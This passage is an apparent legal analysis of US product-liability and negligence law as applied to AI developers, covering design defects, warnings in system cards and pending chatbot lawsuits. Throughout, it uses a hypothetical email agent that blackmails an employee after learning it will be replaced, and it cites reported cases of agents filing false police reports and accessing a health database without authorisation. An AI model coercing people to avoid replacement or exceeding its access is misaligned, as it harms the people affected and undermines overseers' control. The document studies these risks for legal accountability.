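The suit that Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed on 12 November is much broader. They want a judge to freeze the development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they describe incidents including a false report by an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits quote the companies' executives on the danger of catastrophe. These warnings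 show that the executives took the general risk seriously, but they are weaker evidence of carelessness than a laboratory record about a particular model, because they do not identify a specific precaution that a company failed to take.

Florida's attorney general took almost the opposite approach in June. According to Barmann, that suit accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. A developer can therefore be sued for failing to investigate as well as for ignoring what it found.

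## Is a model with a known harmful internal state defectively designed?

Under most design-defect rules, a model is defective if the developer could have sold a safer version that was still worth buying. A harmful internal state is not enough by itself. Jurors applying this test look mainly at the agent and less at how carefully its developer behaved, which may help the employee in the email-agent case. But these rules cover only products, and developers deny that models are products.

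### Is a model a product?

The typical product is an object. The Second Restatement's examples include a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement also counts things such as electricity as products when people buy and use them much as they do objects. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. One federal court rejected a mother's claim over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab her son.

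The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots that played *Game of Thrones* characters. In February 2024 he shot himself moments after a last exchange with one of them. His mother sued, and the company argued that product liability law did not apply because its app was a service.

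The judge let the mother's product claims go ahead in part, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations. The mother alleged, among other design defects, that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. The judge reasoned that the conversations may have harmed Sewell but were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

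*Garcia* is useful to plaintiffs but a weak precedent. A trial court issued the ruling at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and the case settled before anyone tested them. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as rejecting the blanket argument that product liability cannot apply, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that interim wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

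Courts have added little since then. In February 2026, the National Law Review reports, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, for example by reinforcing delusions. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) groups these suits together, but the coordination does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss that suit in April, in a ruling on whether it could continue alongside a similar one in state court. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, partly because ChatGPT "can't be considered a product". No appeals court appears to have settled the question.

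Congress could settle the question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that early legislation rests on guesses about the future and tends to favour large incumbents, and would rather leave new technology to general rules such as tort law.

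In the email-agent case, the developer would point out that a threat consists of words, but the employee has a good answer. The complaint is about a design that let the agent read private mail, pick a victim and send a demand without any check, not about harm from absorbing an idea. Free speech law would also give the developer little help. The *Garcia* judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech, and blackmail is a crime even when a person commits it in words.

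Florida and California both let bystanders sue over defective products, so it matters little that the employee never bought the agent. A developer that supplies only the model may also be liable, even if another company builds the email agent. In *Garcia*, the judge let the mother pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. A component maker can be liable if its component is defective, or if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into a product and this made the product defective.

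### Two tests in California and a third elsewhere

California has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff can win on either. Both come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). In that case, a substitute operator was using a high-lift loader on sloping ground when it began to tip. He jumped out, and falling lumber hit him.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Few buyers of an email assistant would expect it to blackmail employees. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. A driver's experience is enough to judge a car that explodes at a stoplight, but not how a car's frame should perform in an unusual collision.

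The developer would argue that a language model is at least as technical as a car frame. The employee can reply that jurors do not need to understand the model to know that it should not threaten people. Under this test, the employee's lawyer may prefer to say little about interpretability, because the more the claim depends on internal states, the more it looks like a question for experts.

Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury. The developer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product and its users. Under *Barker*, they may use hindsight, so a developer can lose even if it took reasonable care. A rival that sold an identical agent without examining its internal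 states would face the same claim. The memo is still good evidence of the danger, but the plaintiff can bring the claim without it.

In states that follow the Third Restatement, the plaintiff must prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. The plaintiff does not have to build the alternative, because an expert can explain why it was practicable when the developer sold the product. Only foreseeable risks count in these states, so the memo is more valuable there. Florida's supreme court declined to adopt this approach in 2015 and kept the consumer-expectations test, so what the employee must prove depends on where the employee can sue.

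The burden of proof could decide the case, because nobody knows how often email agents threaten people in real offices. Leaving false alarms aside, the hypothetical $600,000 monitor is worth its cost to the large developer only if the agent would otherwise coerce more than 25 people a year, or one in every two million sessions. If jurors can't tell from the evidence whether the true rate is above that, the developer would lose under California's risk-benefit test, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but would win under the Third Restatement, which puts it on the employee.

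### What would a safer email agent look like?

The National Law Review points out that, for most generative AI systems, nobody can explain a particular choice in as much detail as defect analysis traditionally requires. A developer that has traced blackmail to an internal state can supply part of the explanation, so the employee's expert can propose a specific change.

Steering towards calm follows most directly from the research. The developer could apply it whenever a customer used the agent, with very little extra computation. Showing that it works is harder, because a court would need tests of the version on sale at the steering strength the expert proposes, with steering in random directions as a control and enough runs to rule out chance.

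A court would also need to know how well the steered agent does its ordinary job. In the small Gemma study, the steering that eliminated blackmail also made about a quarter of the replies incoherent, which is too many for a commercial email agent. Under the Third Restatement, an alternative design fails if it adds other dangers that are just as serious. Steering towards calm states made one early Claude model more destructive, so an expert would have to count the files the steered agent deleted as well as the blackmail threats it avoided.

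Different training data might be a more lasting remedy. Anthropic has suggested using more examples of people who stay composed under pressure, but an expert who relied on that suggestion alone would be guessing. A second version of the same model, trained further on such examples, would be better evidence if it made fewer threats in unfamiliar tests and handled ordinary mail equally well. The court would also want evidence that the training had reduced the threats rather than made them harder to detect. Few plaintiffs could afford to produce such a version, but the developer's files may contain one, since developers usually try several versions before releasing one.

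The developer's next model might also help the employee's case. California's rule against using later precautions as evidence does not apply to strict liability claims. The state's supreme court held this in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), where a vehicle maker had later changed the metal in its gearboxes. If the next model rarely blackmailed anyone, the employee could present that to the jury as evidence. The developer could reply that it had not yet discovered the method for reducing blackmail when it sold the earlier model.

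A monitored version would leave the model unchanged and hold suspicious messages for a person to check. The court would need to know how many threats the monitor catches before the agent sends them and how many harmless messages it delays, measured on realistic office mail. It would also have to consider the privacy of people whose mail the reviewers read. The published results for probes, which read the model's internal activity, are not impressive, but a second model could instead read each outgoing message and hold any that looked like a threat. Blackmail works only if the victim understands it, so the message may be easier to recognise than the internal activity that came before it.

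A model without email access could not have sent the threat, and no expert is needed to prove that, but it would no longer be an email agent. The Texas Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), observing that a motorcycle with two extra wheels and a cab would be safer but would not be a motorcycle. An agent that drafts replies and waits for a person to send them is a better candidate for a safer alternative design, because it still does much of the work. A court would need figures on how much time it saves compared with the fully automatic agent, and on how often people approve drafts without reading them.

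An employee's lawyer would probably lead with the drafts-only agent or the monitor on outgoing messages. Both use familiar technology and would work whatever the internal state turns out to be. Steering is the newest proposal and the easiest to attack.

The alternative design a plaintiff proposes generally must have been feasible when the developer supplied the product. That date is hard to determine for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer supplies the model again each day, so a plaintiff could argue that a remedy discovered in March was feasible for the version that made a threat in June. No court appears to have decided this question for AI.

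### Gilead and the safer drug

Suppose the developer had begun work on a calmer version of the agent and then put it aside. The employee might want to sue the developer for not finishing it sooner. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar claim about medicines in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, in an opinion by Justice Groban (2026) issued on 3 August.

Gilead Sciences sells two HIV drugs based on the same compound, tenofovir. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first, TDF, in October 2001. Gilead then compared it with the second, TAF, in a 14-day trial in which 20 subjects took TAF and 10 took TDF. The plaintiffs say the trial confirmed that TAF worked as well at a much lower dose, with less risk to the kidneys, bones and teeth.

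Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004 and resumed in 2010. It won approval for TAF in November 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired. The plaintiffs, who said TDF had injured them, alleged that Gilead had held TAF back to protect sales of TDF. Gilead denied knowing that TAF was safer and argued that the trial had not shown a meaningful improvement.

The plaintiffs conceded that the drug TDF was not defective and sued for ordinary negligence. A court of appeal allowed the claim in 2024, but the Supreme Court reversed, six to one. It held that a drug manufacturer owes users of a nondefective drug no duty of care when deciding whether and when to bring an allegedly safer alternative to market.

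The court left open whether a manufacturer can ever be negligent if its product has no defect. It expressed "substantial doubt" that it can, because plaintiffs who could not prove a defect could then avoid the defect tests by calling the company's conduct unreasonable. It assumed for the sake of argument that a broader duty might exist, and found that the *Rowland* factors justified an exception to it.

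Much of the opinion is about what a company can learn from early studies. Small, short trials miss rare and slow-developing side effects. Groban cites FDA estimates that about a third of drugs in second-phase trials advance to the third phase, and that only 25% to 30% of those advance further. On this view, a company cannot really know that a new drug is safer until it has completed large trials and won FDA approval, so it cannot foresee that a delay will hurt anyone. These rates cover drugs of all kinds. TAF probably had better odds because it was closely related to an approved drug, but the court was judging a whole category of decisions, not just this drug.

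The court also thought the delay was too remote from the injuries. TAF might have failed its later trials, the FDA might have rejected it, or doctors might have kept prescribing TDF. The burden would also have been heavy, since Gilead had estimated that bringing TAF to market would cost about $100 million. Companies might also avoid studying backup drugs if the results could later support a lawsuit.

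Chief Justice Guerrero agreed only with the result. She thought California precedent had required a defect in negligence claims against manufacturers for at least fifty years, and that the majority had created needless uncertainty for other industries by assuming otherwise. Justice Kruger joined the majority but wrote separately, with two colleagues, to stress that the majority had made this assumption only for the sake of argument.

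Justice Evans dissented, accusing the majority of giving drug companies "sweeping immunity". She would have let a jury decide what Gilead knew. She pointed out that patients who needed tenofovir could get it only from Gilead, which held the exclusive rights. She also doubted that a company learns much about its own drug from FDA approval, since the company supplies the data. That is a fair point, but the large trials that come before approval do produce new knowledge, and Gilead had not yet run them.

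Two law firms that defend companies read the decision slightly differently. Reed Smith's *No Duty to Innovate* (2026) concludes that it effectively ends such claims in California. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) also describes their prospects as poor, and reports that four justices sympathised with requiring a defect. But the firm, which represented industry groups in the case, notes that the court did not decide the question for companies outside the drug industry.

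### How well does the comparison fit?

The developer can argue that its memo is as provisional as Gilead's trial. The main blackmail research used an unreleased version of Claude, and the small Gemma study had about as many runs per condition as Gilead's trial had people taking TAF. A developer also tries many versions of a model. If it had a duty to finish every version that looked safer in an early test, it would face the same kind of second-guessing that worried the court.

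But the developer does not need a regulator's approval to update its model, or a doctor to prescribe the new version. Early tests are also much easier to repeat. *Gemotions* ran 400 blackmail trials on a model that fits on one consumer graphics card, whereas Groban cites a median cost of $19 million for phase 3 drug trials. Measuring a rare danger in ordinary use can still take millions of sessions, though.

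The most important difference is that the employee claims the agent is defective. Groban expressly leaves such claims unaffected, and says that even a drug company could be liable for negligent design if the benefits of an alternative outweighed the burden of adopting it. California exempts prescription drugs, but not software, from strict liability for design. The employee should therefore argue that the agent on sale needed a check on its outgoing mail, because a complaint that the developer took too long to produce a calmer model would be much closer to the claim that failed.

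The developer could still use part of the court's reasoning. Groban is more comfortable with defect claims partly because juries can judge them on "relatively complete scientific evidence" from the time of sale. Drugs have such evidence because the FDA requires large trials before sale. A developer may release a model after far less testing, so the evidence on its release date can be nearly as limited as Gilead's was in 2004. The employee has a strong reply. Gilead had not put TAF on sale, whereas the developer chose to sell its agent when it knew this little.

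Gilead also makes it risky for developers to insist that their models are services. A California developer whose model is a product can argue that a plaintiff who fails to prove a defect cannot recover for negligence instead. If the model is a service, the developer avoids the strict liability claim but loses that argument, and it owes the ordinary care that section 1714 requires of everyone. A developer that has documented how its agent behaves under pressure might therefore be better off if the model counts as a product.

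### Is the state an unavoidable part of the model?

Finally, the developer argues that it could not have built the model without the state. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of desperate people, and Hollowell found emotion patterns even in a model that had not been trained as an assistant. A model that could not represent desperation might also fail to understand a desperate customer.

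The law makes some allowance for dangers that come with a useful product. The Second Restatement's commentary explains that good whiskey is not defective just because it makes people drunk. It also defends the old rabies vaccine, which could have serious side effects but protected people from a fatal disease. California courts have applied the vaccine rule mainly to medical products, so an AI developer would be asking them to extend it.

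The justices in Gilead discussed *Mexicali Rose v. Superior Court* (1992), in which a customer swallowed a chicken bone in an enchilada. Because the bone was natural to the food, it was not a defect, but the restaurant still had to take reasonable care to remove it. The employee could similarly say that desperation is natural to human text and that the developer must still stop it from leading to threats. The employee could use the case only as an analogy, because the court limited that rule to restaurants and Groban thought it a poor guide to drug development.

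A better reply is that a model can have the state without making threats. Anthropic says that the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone, and there is no reason to think that it lost the ability to represent desperation. Even if every model trained on human writing has such a state, a developer still chooses how to train the model further, which mailboxes it can access, and whether anyone checks its messages before they go out, and the developer can be at fault for those choices.

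The developer does not have to make threats impossible. In *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.* (1970), the California Supreme Court said that a manufacturer must make its product's design safe for its intended use but need not make it accident-proof. If the developer had adopted every safeguard that was worth its cost and the agent still made threats very rarely, the design would probably pass the risk-benefit test, even if the model still had the desperation pattern. The employee might still win under the consumer expectations test, which does not include the cost of a safer design.

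## Whom must the developer warn, and does a system card count?

A product with an acceptable design can still be defective if it lacks a necessary warning. The email agent's developer will say that it gave one, because its system card briefly describes the blackmail tests. Whether that is enough depends on what the description included, whether customers were likely to see it, and what they could have done in response.

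### What the plaintiff must prove

California's standard jury instruction on strict liability for failure to warn requires the product's risks to have been known or knowable when the defendant distributed it. The risks must also have posed a substantial danger in foreseeable use, and ordinary consumers would not have recognised them. The defendant must have failed to warn adequately, and that failure must have been a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff.

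The phrase "known or knowable" comes from *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). An electrician at a naval shipyard had worked for decades near people installing and removing asbestos insulation. He argued that strict liability does not depend on fault, so it made no difference whether the manufacturers could have known of the danger. The California Supreme Court disagreed and allowed manufacturers to show that the best scientific knowledge generally recognised at the time would not have revealed the danger.

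The email agent's developer actually knew of the risk, so it cannot use this defence. A rival could learn of the behaviour from published research, but probably not yet of the role an internal state plays in it. Every developer may therefore have to warn about the behaviour, but a developer probably has to warn about a trigger only if it has found that trigger in its own model.

The negligence version depends on what a reasonable manufacturer would have known and warned about. *Anderson* illustrates the difference with a manufacturer whose own tests contradict the rest of the scientific community. That manufacturer might reasonably decide not to warn, and so avoid liability for negligence, but it would still be strictly liable if scientists knew of the danger. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it retested the final version of its agent, saw almost no blackmail and left out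 the warning. That decision would be harder to defend under strict liability, which applies only if the model is a product. In states that follow the Third Restatement, the two versions are nearly the same because both depend on which warnings were reasonable.

Neither version requires a warning about every worrying result. In *Finn v. G. D. Searle & Co.* (1984), a drug case, the California Supreme Court said that if manufacturers had to pass on every speculative hint of danger, doctors would give less attention to the warnings that mattered. A single odd steering result would probably be too speculative to require a warning, but repeated blackmail by an unsteered model would not be.

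### What makes a warning adequate

Under the Third Restatement's commentary, courts should consider a warning's content, how easy it is to understand, how forceful it is and who is likely to read it. An accurate warning can therefore still be inadequate. In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a baby died after drinking furniture polish. The label warned prominently that the polish could catch fire, but put the warning about swallowing it in less conspicuous text. The mother had noticed only the fire warning. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, reasoning that the company could not blame her for missing a warning unlikely to catch her eye.

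Adding text can make this problem worse. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a construction worker burned by leaking propane argued that the cylinders should have carried more detailed warnings. The court ruled for the supplier, observing that "the inclusion of each extra item dilutes the punch of every other item".

A company's advertising can also undo its warnings. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a patient died after taking an antibiotic whose printed label disclosed the fatal risk. The California Supreme Court allowed the jury to find that the company's sales campaign had led doctors to discount the warning. If the developer promises on its sales page that firms can trust the email agent with every inbox, it will have trouble relying on a warning it published elsewhere.

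### Can a research paper or a system card do the job?

A research paper is a poor warning because it is written for other scientists, and a firm buying an email agent has no reason to look for it. Publishing one may even hurt the developer in court, since the paper can be used to prove what the developer knew but doesn't show that the developer told its customers.

A system card has a better claim to count as a warning, because the developer publishes it with the model and describes known risks in it. But some cards run to hundreds of pages and are meant for researchers, journalists and regulators as well as customers. The blackmail results may appear between a chemistry evaluation and a discussion of the model's welfare, and they may describe an early version that no customer can use. An office manager setting up an email agent will almost certainly not read that far.

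A long system card may still be an adequate warning. American prescription drug labels are also long, but they open with a page of highlights and put the gravest risks in a box at the top. A system card could do the same, or the developer could put the warning on the screen where a customer gives the agent permission to send mail. The warning would be most effective there because the person reading it is deciding how much freedom the agent should have.

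Another weakness of the email agent's card is that it is shorter than the memo. If the card reported the threats but left out the trigger, the employee's lawyer would compare the two documents and ask why customers were told less. Plaintiffs already use omissions from system cards in this way. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint by a woman whose stalker used ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI had an internal flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity that appears in none of its system cards. That omission is weaker evidence than the complaint suggests, since a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it detects misuse. Those reasons would not justify hiding from customers what makes their own agent dangerous.

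### A warning a deployer could use

Many companies would be tempted to write something like this:

> Like all AI systems, the agent may occasionally behave in unexpected or inappropriate ways, and users should exercise judgement.

A firm that read this would learn nothing about blackmail and would have no particular reason to change a setting. A useful warning would be closer to this:

> In staged tests, this agent threatened to expose an employee's affair after reading that other software would replace it. We do not know how often this happens in ordinary use, so have a person approve every message the agent sends, and do not give it access to mail about its replacement.

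The second version includes the harm, the event that triggered it and two precautions. It also includes the fact that nobody has measured how often the harm occurs in actual use, so a customer would not mistake a laboratory result for a forecast. If the agent reads every mailbox in a firm, keeping news of a replacement from it may be impractical, and the firm would then have to rely mainly on the approval step.

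The useful version of the warning doesn't mention desperation or an internal state, because a customer that reaches the model through the developer's servers cannot see its internal activity and so could not act on that information. The interpretability finding helps customers only after the developer translates it into events they can recognise and settings they can change. Here, the finding supports the warning's reference to replacement. If the researchers had also found that the state rises after repeated failures, customers would need a warning about repeated failures too.

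### When another company builds the product

Now suppose the developer sells only the model, and a software company builds the email agent and sells it to the firm. The developer might argue that a company able to build an agent does not need to be told how language models behave.

California accepts a version of this argument. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician had inhaled a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant is heated. The manufacturer did not have to warn him, because trained members of his trade already knew, or should have known, about the danger. People who build on language models do not belong to a comparable trade. Technicians like Johnson had to pass an exam before handling refrigerant, but anyone who pays for access to a model can build an agent. A bank with its own AI testing team might count as a sophisticated user, but a dentist's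 office that bought a plug-in would not.

Even an expert buyer may know only part of a product's danger. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a supplier sold crocidolite, a particularly dangerous kind of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, which made pipes from it. William Webb handled the pipes at a warehouse and later developed mesothelioma. The California Supreme Court held that a supplier can satisfy its duty to warn people further down the supply chain by relying on an intermediary, but only if it warned the intermediary adequately, or knew that the intermediary was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the intermediary to pass the warning on. The supplier lost. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but there was no proof that it knew crocidolite was more dangerous than other kinds.

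The software company would be in much the same position as Johns-Manville. It has surely heard that AI agents misbehave, as almost every business has since the attack on Hugging Face. But only the developer knows that this model makes threats when it reads about its own replacement. The publicity therefore does not excuse the developer from warning the software company, though it might support an argument that some risk from agents is obvious.

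If the developer does warn the software company, the next issue is whether it can rely on that company to warn the firm. Courts consider how serious the danger is, how reliable the intermediary seems and whether the supplier could practically warn people directly. The developer usually cannot identify the software company's customers, which favours relying on the company. But a company selling an email agent has an obvious commercial reason not to mention blackmail. The developer's reliance would be more reasonable if the contract required the company to display a specified warning, especially if the developer checked that the warning appeared.

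### The employee never sees it

None of these warnings reaches the employee the agent blackmails. That employee did not choose the agent or set its permissions, and may first learn of the danger from the threat. An earlier warning would hardly have helped, because an employee can do little about an agent that already reads the office mail. Under the Third Restatement's commentary, warnings should go to people who can reduce or avoid the risk, which here means the firm.

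The employee can still sue the developer for failing to warn the firm, arguing that a well-informed firm would have required approval of outgoing messages. But that claim fails if the developer clearly warned the firm and the firm ignored the warning. People outside the firm have even less protection. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs describe an incident in which an agent accessed an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation. A warning to the agent's user could have protected the patients in such a database only if the user acted on it.

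This is why the law does not always let a seller choose between warning and redesign. The Second Restatement's commentary said sellers could assume that people would read and heed a warning. The Third Restatement rejects that approach. A seller must design a risk out of its product if it reasonably can and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. The Massachusetts case of *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978) shows the reasoning. A sanitation worker lost a foot in the compacting mechanism of a garbage truck, and the danger was obvious. The court held that a manufacturer cannot escape liability by warning of a serious injury that a slight change in design would prevent.

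Suppose the hypothetical large developer, whose agents commit 50 coercive acts a year, gives a clear warning that leads 40% of its customers to require approval of outgoing mail. If approval always works and threats are spread evenly among customers, the warning would prevent 20 acts and leave 30. The $600,000 monitor would stop 18 of those, preventing $720,000 in losses at $40,000 each, so the developer should still install it, leaving false alarms aside. The monitor would no longer be worth its cost only if the warning prevented more than half of all threats. Since a warning costs almost nothing, a careful developer would normally provide both the warning and the monitor.

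### Discoveries after release

So far the developer has known about the internal state before selling the agent. Researchers may just as easily find it three months later. Section 10 of the Third Restatement on products liability requires a warning after sale if a reasonable seller would give one, and sets four conditions:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
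- The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- The warning can effectively reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The Michigan case *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959) shows why the second and third conditions matter. General Motors discovered a brake defect in some of its 1953 Buicks and told its dealers to fix the cars that came in, but did not tell the owners. One owner's brakes failed and he took the car to a dealer. A mechanic who had forgotten about the brakes drove it into a colleague, crushing the colleague's leg. The court held that the company should have warned the owners promptly. The injured man, like the blackmailed employee, had bought nothing and received no warning.

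State courts disagree about how far this duty extends. A California appeals court said in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a breast implant case, that a manufacturer's duty to warn continues for as long as people use the product. But the Illinois Supreme Court said in *Jablonski v. Ford* (2011) that manufacturers need not warn about defects they first discover after a product has left their control.

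A model that runs on its developer's servers never leaves the developer's control, so even the Illinois rule may offer little protection. The developer has an account for every direct customer and can show each one a notice at the next login, which easily satisfies the conditions about identifying and reaching people. A plaintiff could also argue, as with design, that each day's use is a new supply. If courts agree, the ordinary duty to warn applies and section 10 is unnecessary. The developer would then be treated as knowing everything it learned between the launch and the day of the threat.

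Later training can also make an old warning wrong. Suppose a firm received an accurate warning in March that its agent reacts harmfully to news of its replacement. By June, the updated agent may no longer react to that news but may threaten suppliers over unpaid invoices. A developer that updates the model without retesting it cannot assume that its earlier warning still covers the danger.

Releasing a model's weights weakens almost all of this. The developer may know only that somebody downloaded a file, and copies can pass from one company to another without its knowledge. Many users will also have trained the model further, so a finding about the original may not apply to their versions. The developer can still easily put a notice on the download page and publish an advisory, but it cannot make anyone read them. Since later warnings will reach so few users, the warning at release has to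 be better.

One advantage of open weights is that a business holding them can read the model's internal activity, so the developer could publish the probe for deployers to run. But publishing it would also show anyone who wanted a more coercive agent which direction to steer the model in, and the developer would have to consider that risk first.

### Two duties in the chatbot suits

Most current warning claims against AI developers concern chatbots that allegedly harmed their users or encouraged users to harm others. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that NPR had counted more than 30 suits over harms involving chatbot users before a new group arrived in early September. In one of them, Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous. These cases often combine a duty to warn users about a product's risks with a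 duty to warn someone else about a dangerous user.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* pleads the first duty in its usual form. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, attempted suicide in March 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ for weeks beforehand. The complaint includes a strict liability claim under the known-or-knowable standard and a separate negligence claim. It alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe without adequately warning about psychological dependency or the special danger to vulnerable users. It argues that with such warnings, Lines would have used ChatGPT less and his family and friends could have watched over him.

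OpenAI could answer that a person in a manic episode might not heed a warning, which is probably why the complaint also mentions family and friends. Timing is another difficulty. Some of the complaint's most striking evidence, including OpenAI's statements about how its safeguards performed, dates from August and October 2025, months after the attempt. The test in *Anderson* is what was known or knowable when the defendant distributed the product. The complaint does allege that OpenAI's safety staff had raised concerns before the model's release, and that updates in November 2024 and January 2025 deepened users' attachment. Lines might use those updates to argue for a later distribution date, but that date would still be earlier than the company's public statements.

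Jane Doe, the plaintiff in the stalking case, is suing over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT, not her own. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and produced dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. Her law firm, Edelson PC, pleads failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence. It argues that the people a user targets cannot recognise the risk, and that warnings would have helped users, outsiders and OpenAI to detect the danger sooner.

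This is a weak claim about product warnings, because such a warning would ordinarily reach only users and probably would not have deterred Doe's stalker. Her allegations about what OpenAI knew of this man are much stronger. She says that the company deactivated his account in August 2025 but soon restored it, and that it called her November report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action. She wants OpenAI to warn the people its records identify as targets.

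This second duty has a different legal basis. People generally have no duty to protect someone from a third person unless they have a special relationship with either of them. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that the therapist had to take reasonable steps to protect her. Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026) avoids having to establish a special relationship by relying on a rule about defendants' own conduct, under which nobody may expose another person to an unreasonable risk of harm from a third party's foreseeable acts. Doe's lawyers say OpenAI did so by designing a chatbot that validated delusions and then restoring access to it for a man the company had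 already flagged.

OpenAI disputes any such duty in other cases. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Victims and families suing over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that the company was negligent in not reporting the shooter's chats to the police. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account, but the shooter opened another (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI's September motions argued that those cases belong in British Columbia.

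OpenAI says its policy is to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). A voluntary policy doesn't necessarily create a legal duty, but users may rely on what they believe the policy to be. In another suit, Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT told a man that describing imminent plans for suicide would bring in the police. It says he described such plans, nobody came, and he died. The two duties overlap in this case, because a product warning could have told him that nobody was monitoring his conversations.

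The email agent's case falls mainly under the first duty, since the danger came from the product rather than a user. The second duty would become relevant if the developer's monitoring caught the agent sending the threat. The developer would then know of an identifiable victim, as the therapist in *Tarasoff* did, and it could not say that the danger came from an independent third person. It would probably have to stop the agent and alert the firm quickly. Warning the employee directly might also be reasonable, at least if the firm did not respond.

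### What courts have decided

Doe has won a temporary order, though not one about product warnings. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn required OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs. Doe had also asked the court to make OpenAI notify other potential victims and the police, but the reported order does not require this. A legal blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), objects that the order may restrict the man's freedom of speech in a case to which he is not a party. That objection is much weaker against an order to warn somebody, because the user would still be free to speak.

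Other plaintiffs have survived early motions. The murder-suicide case that Judge Richard Seeborg allowed to continue in April includes both forms of failure to warn, according to Courthouse News, but his ruling did not address the merits of those claims. The mother in *Garcia* also pleaded failure to warn. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement supporting her, says that the judge denied the motions to dismiss almost entirely. The case later settled, which left open what an adequate warning would have included.

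More rulings are likely because the claims are now spread across many courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and also cite agents that acted deceptively or maliciously against their users' intentions. A state can win a deception claim by proving that a company's reassurances were misleading, without proving which warning would have prevented an injury. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a system card is an adequate warning, or whether a developer must tell customers about a harmful internal state.

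## Can a victim prove that the internal state caused a harm the law compensates?

The employee must prove that the developer's wrongdoing caused the threat, and that the law compensates distress and lost income. Without both, the developer owes the employee nothing, even if it was careless, sold a defective agent and warned nobody. Causation may be easier to prove than it looks if the employee's lawyer chooses carefully what to prove, but the type of loss is the bigger obstacle.

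### From "can cause" to "did cause"

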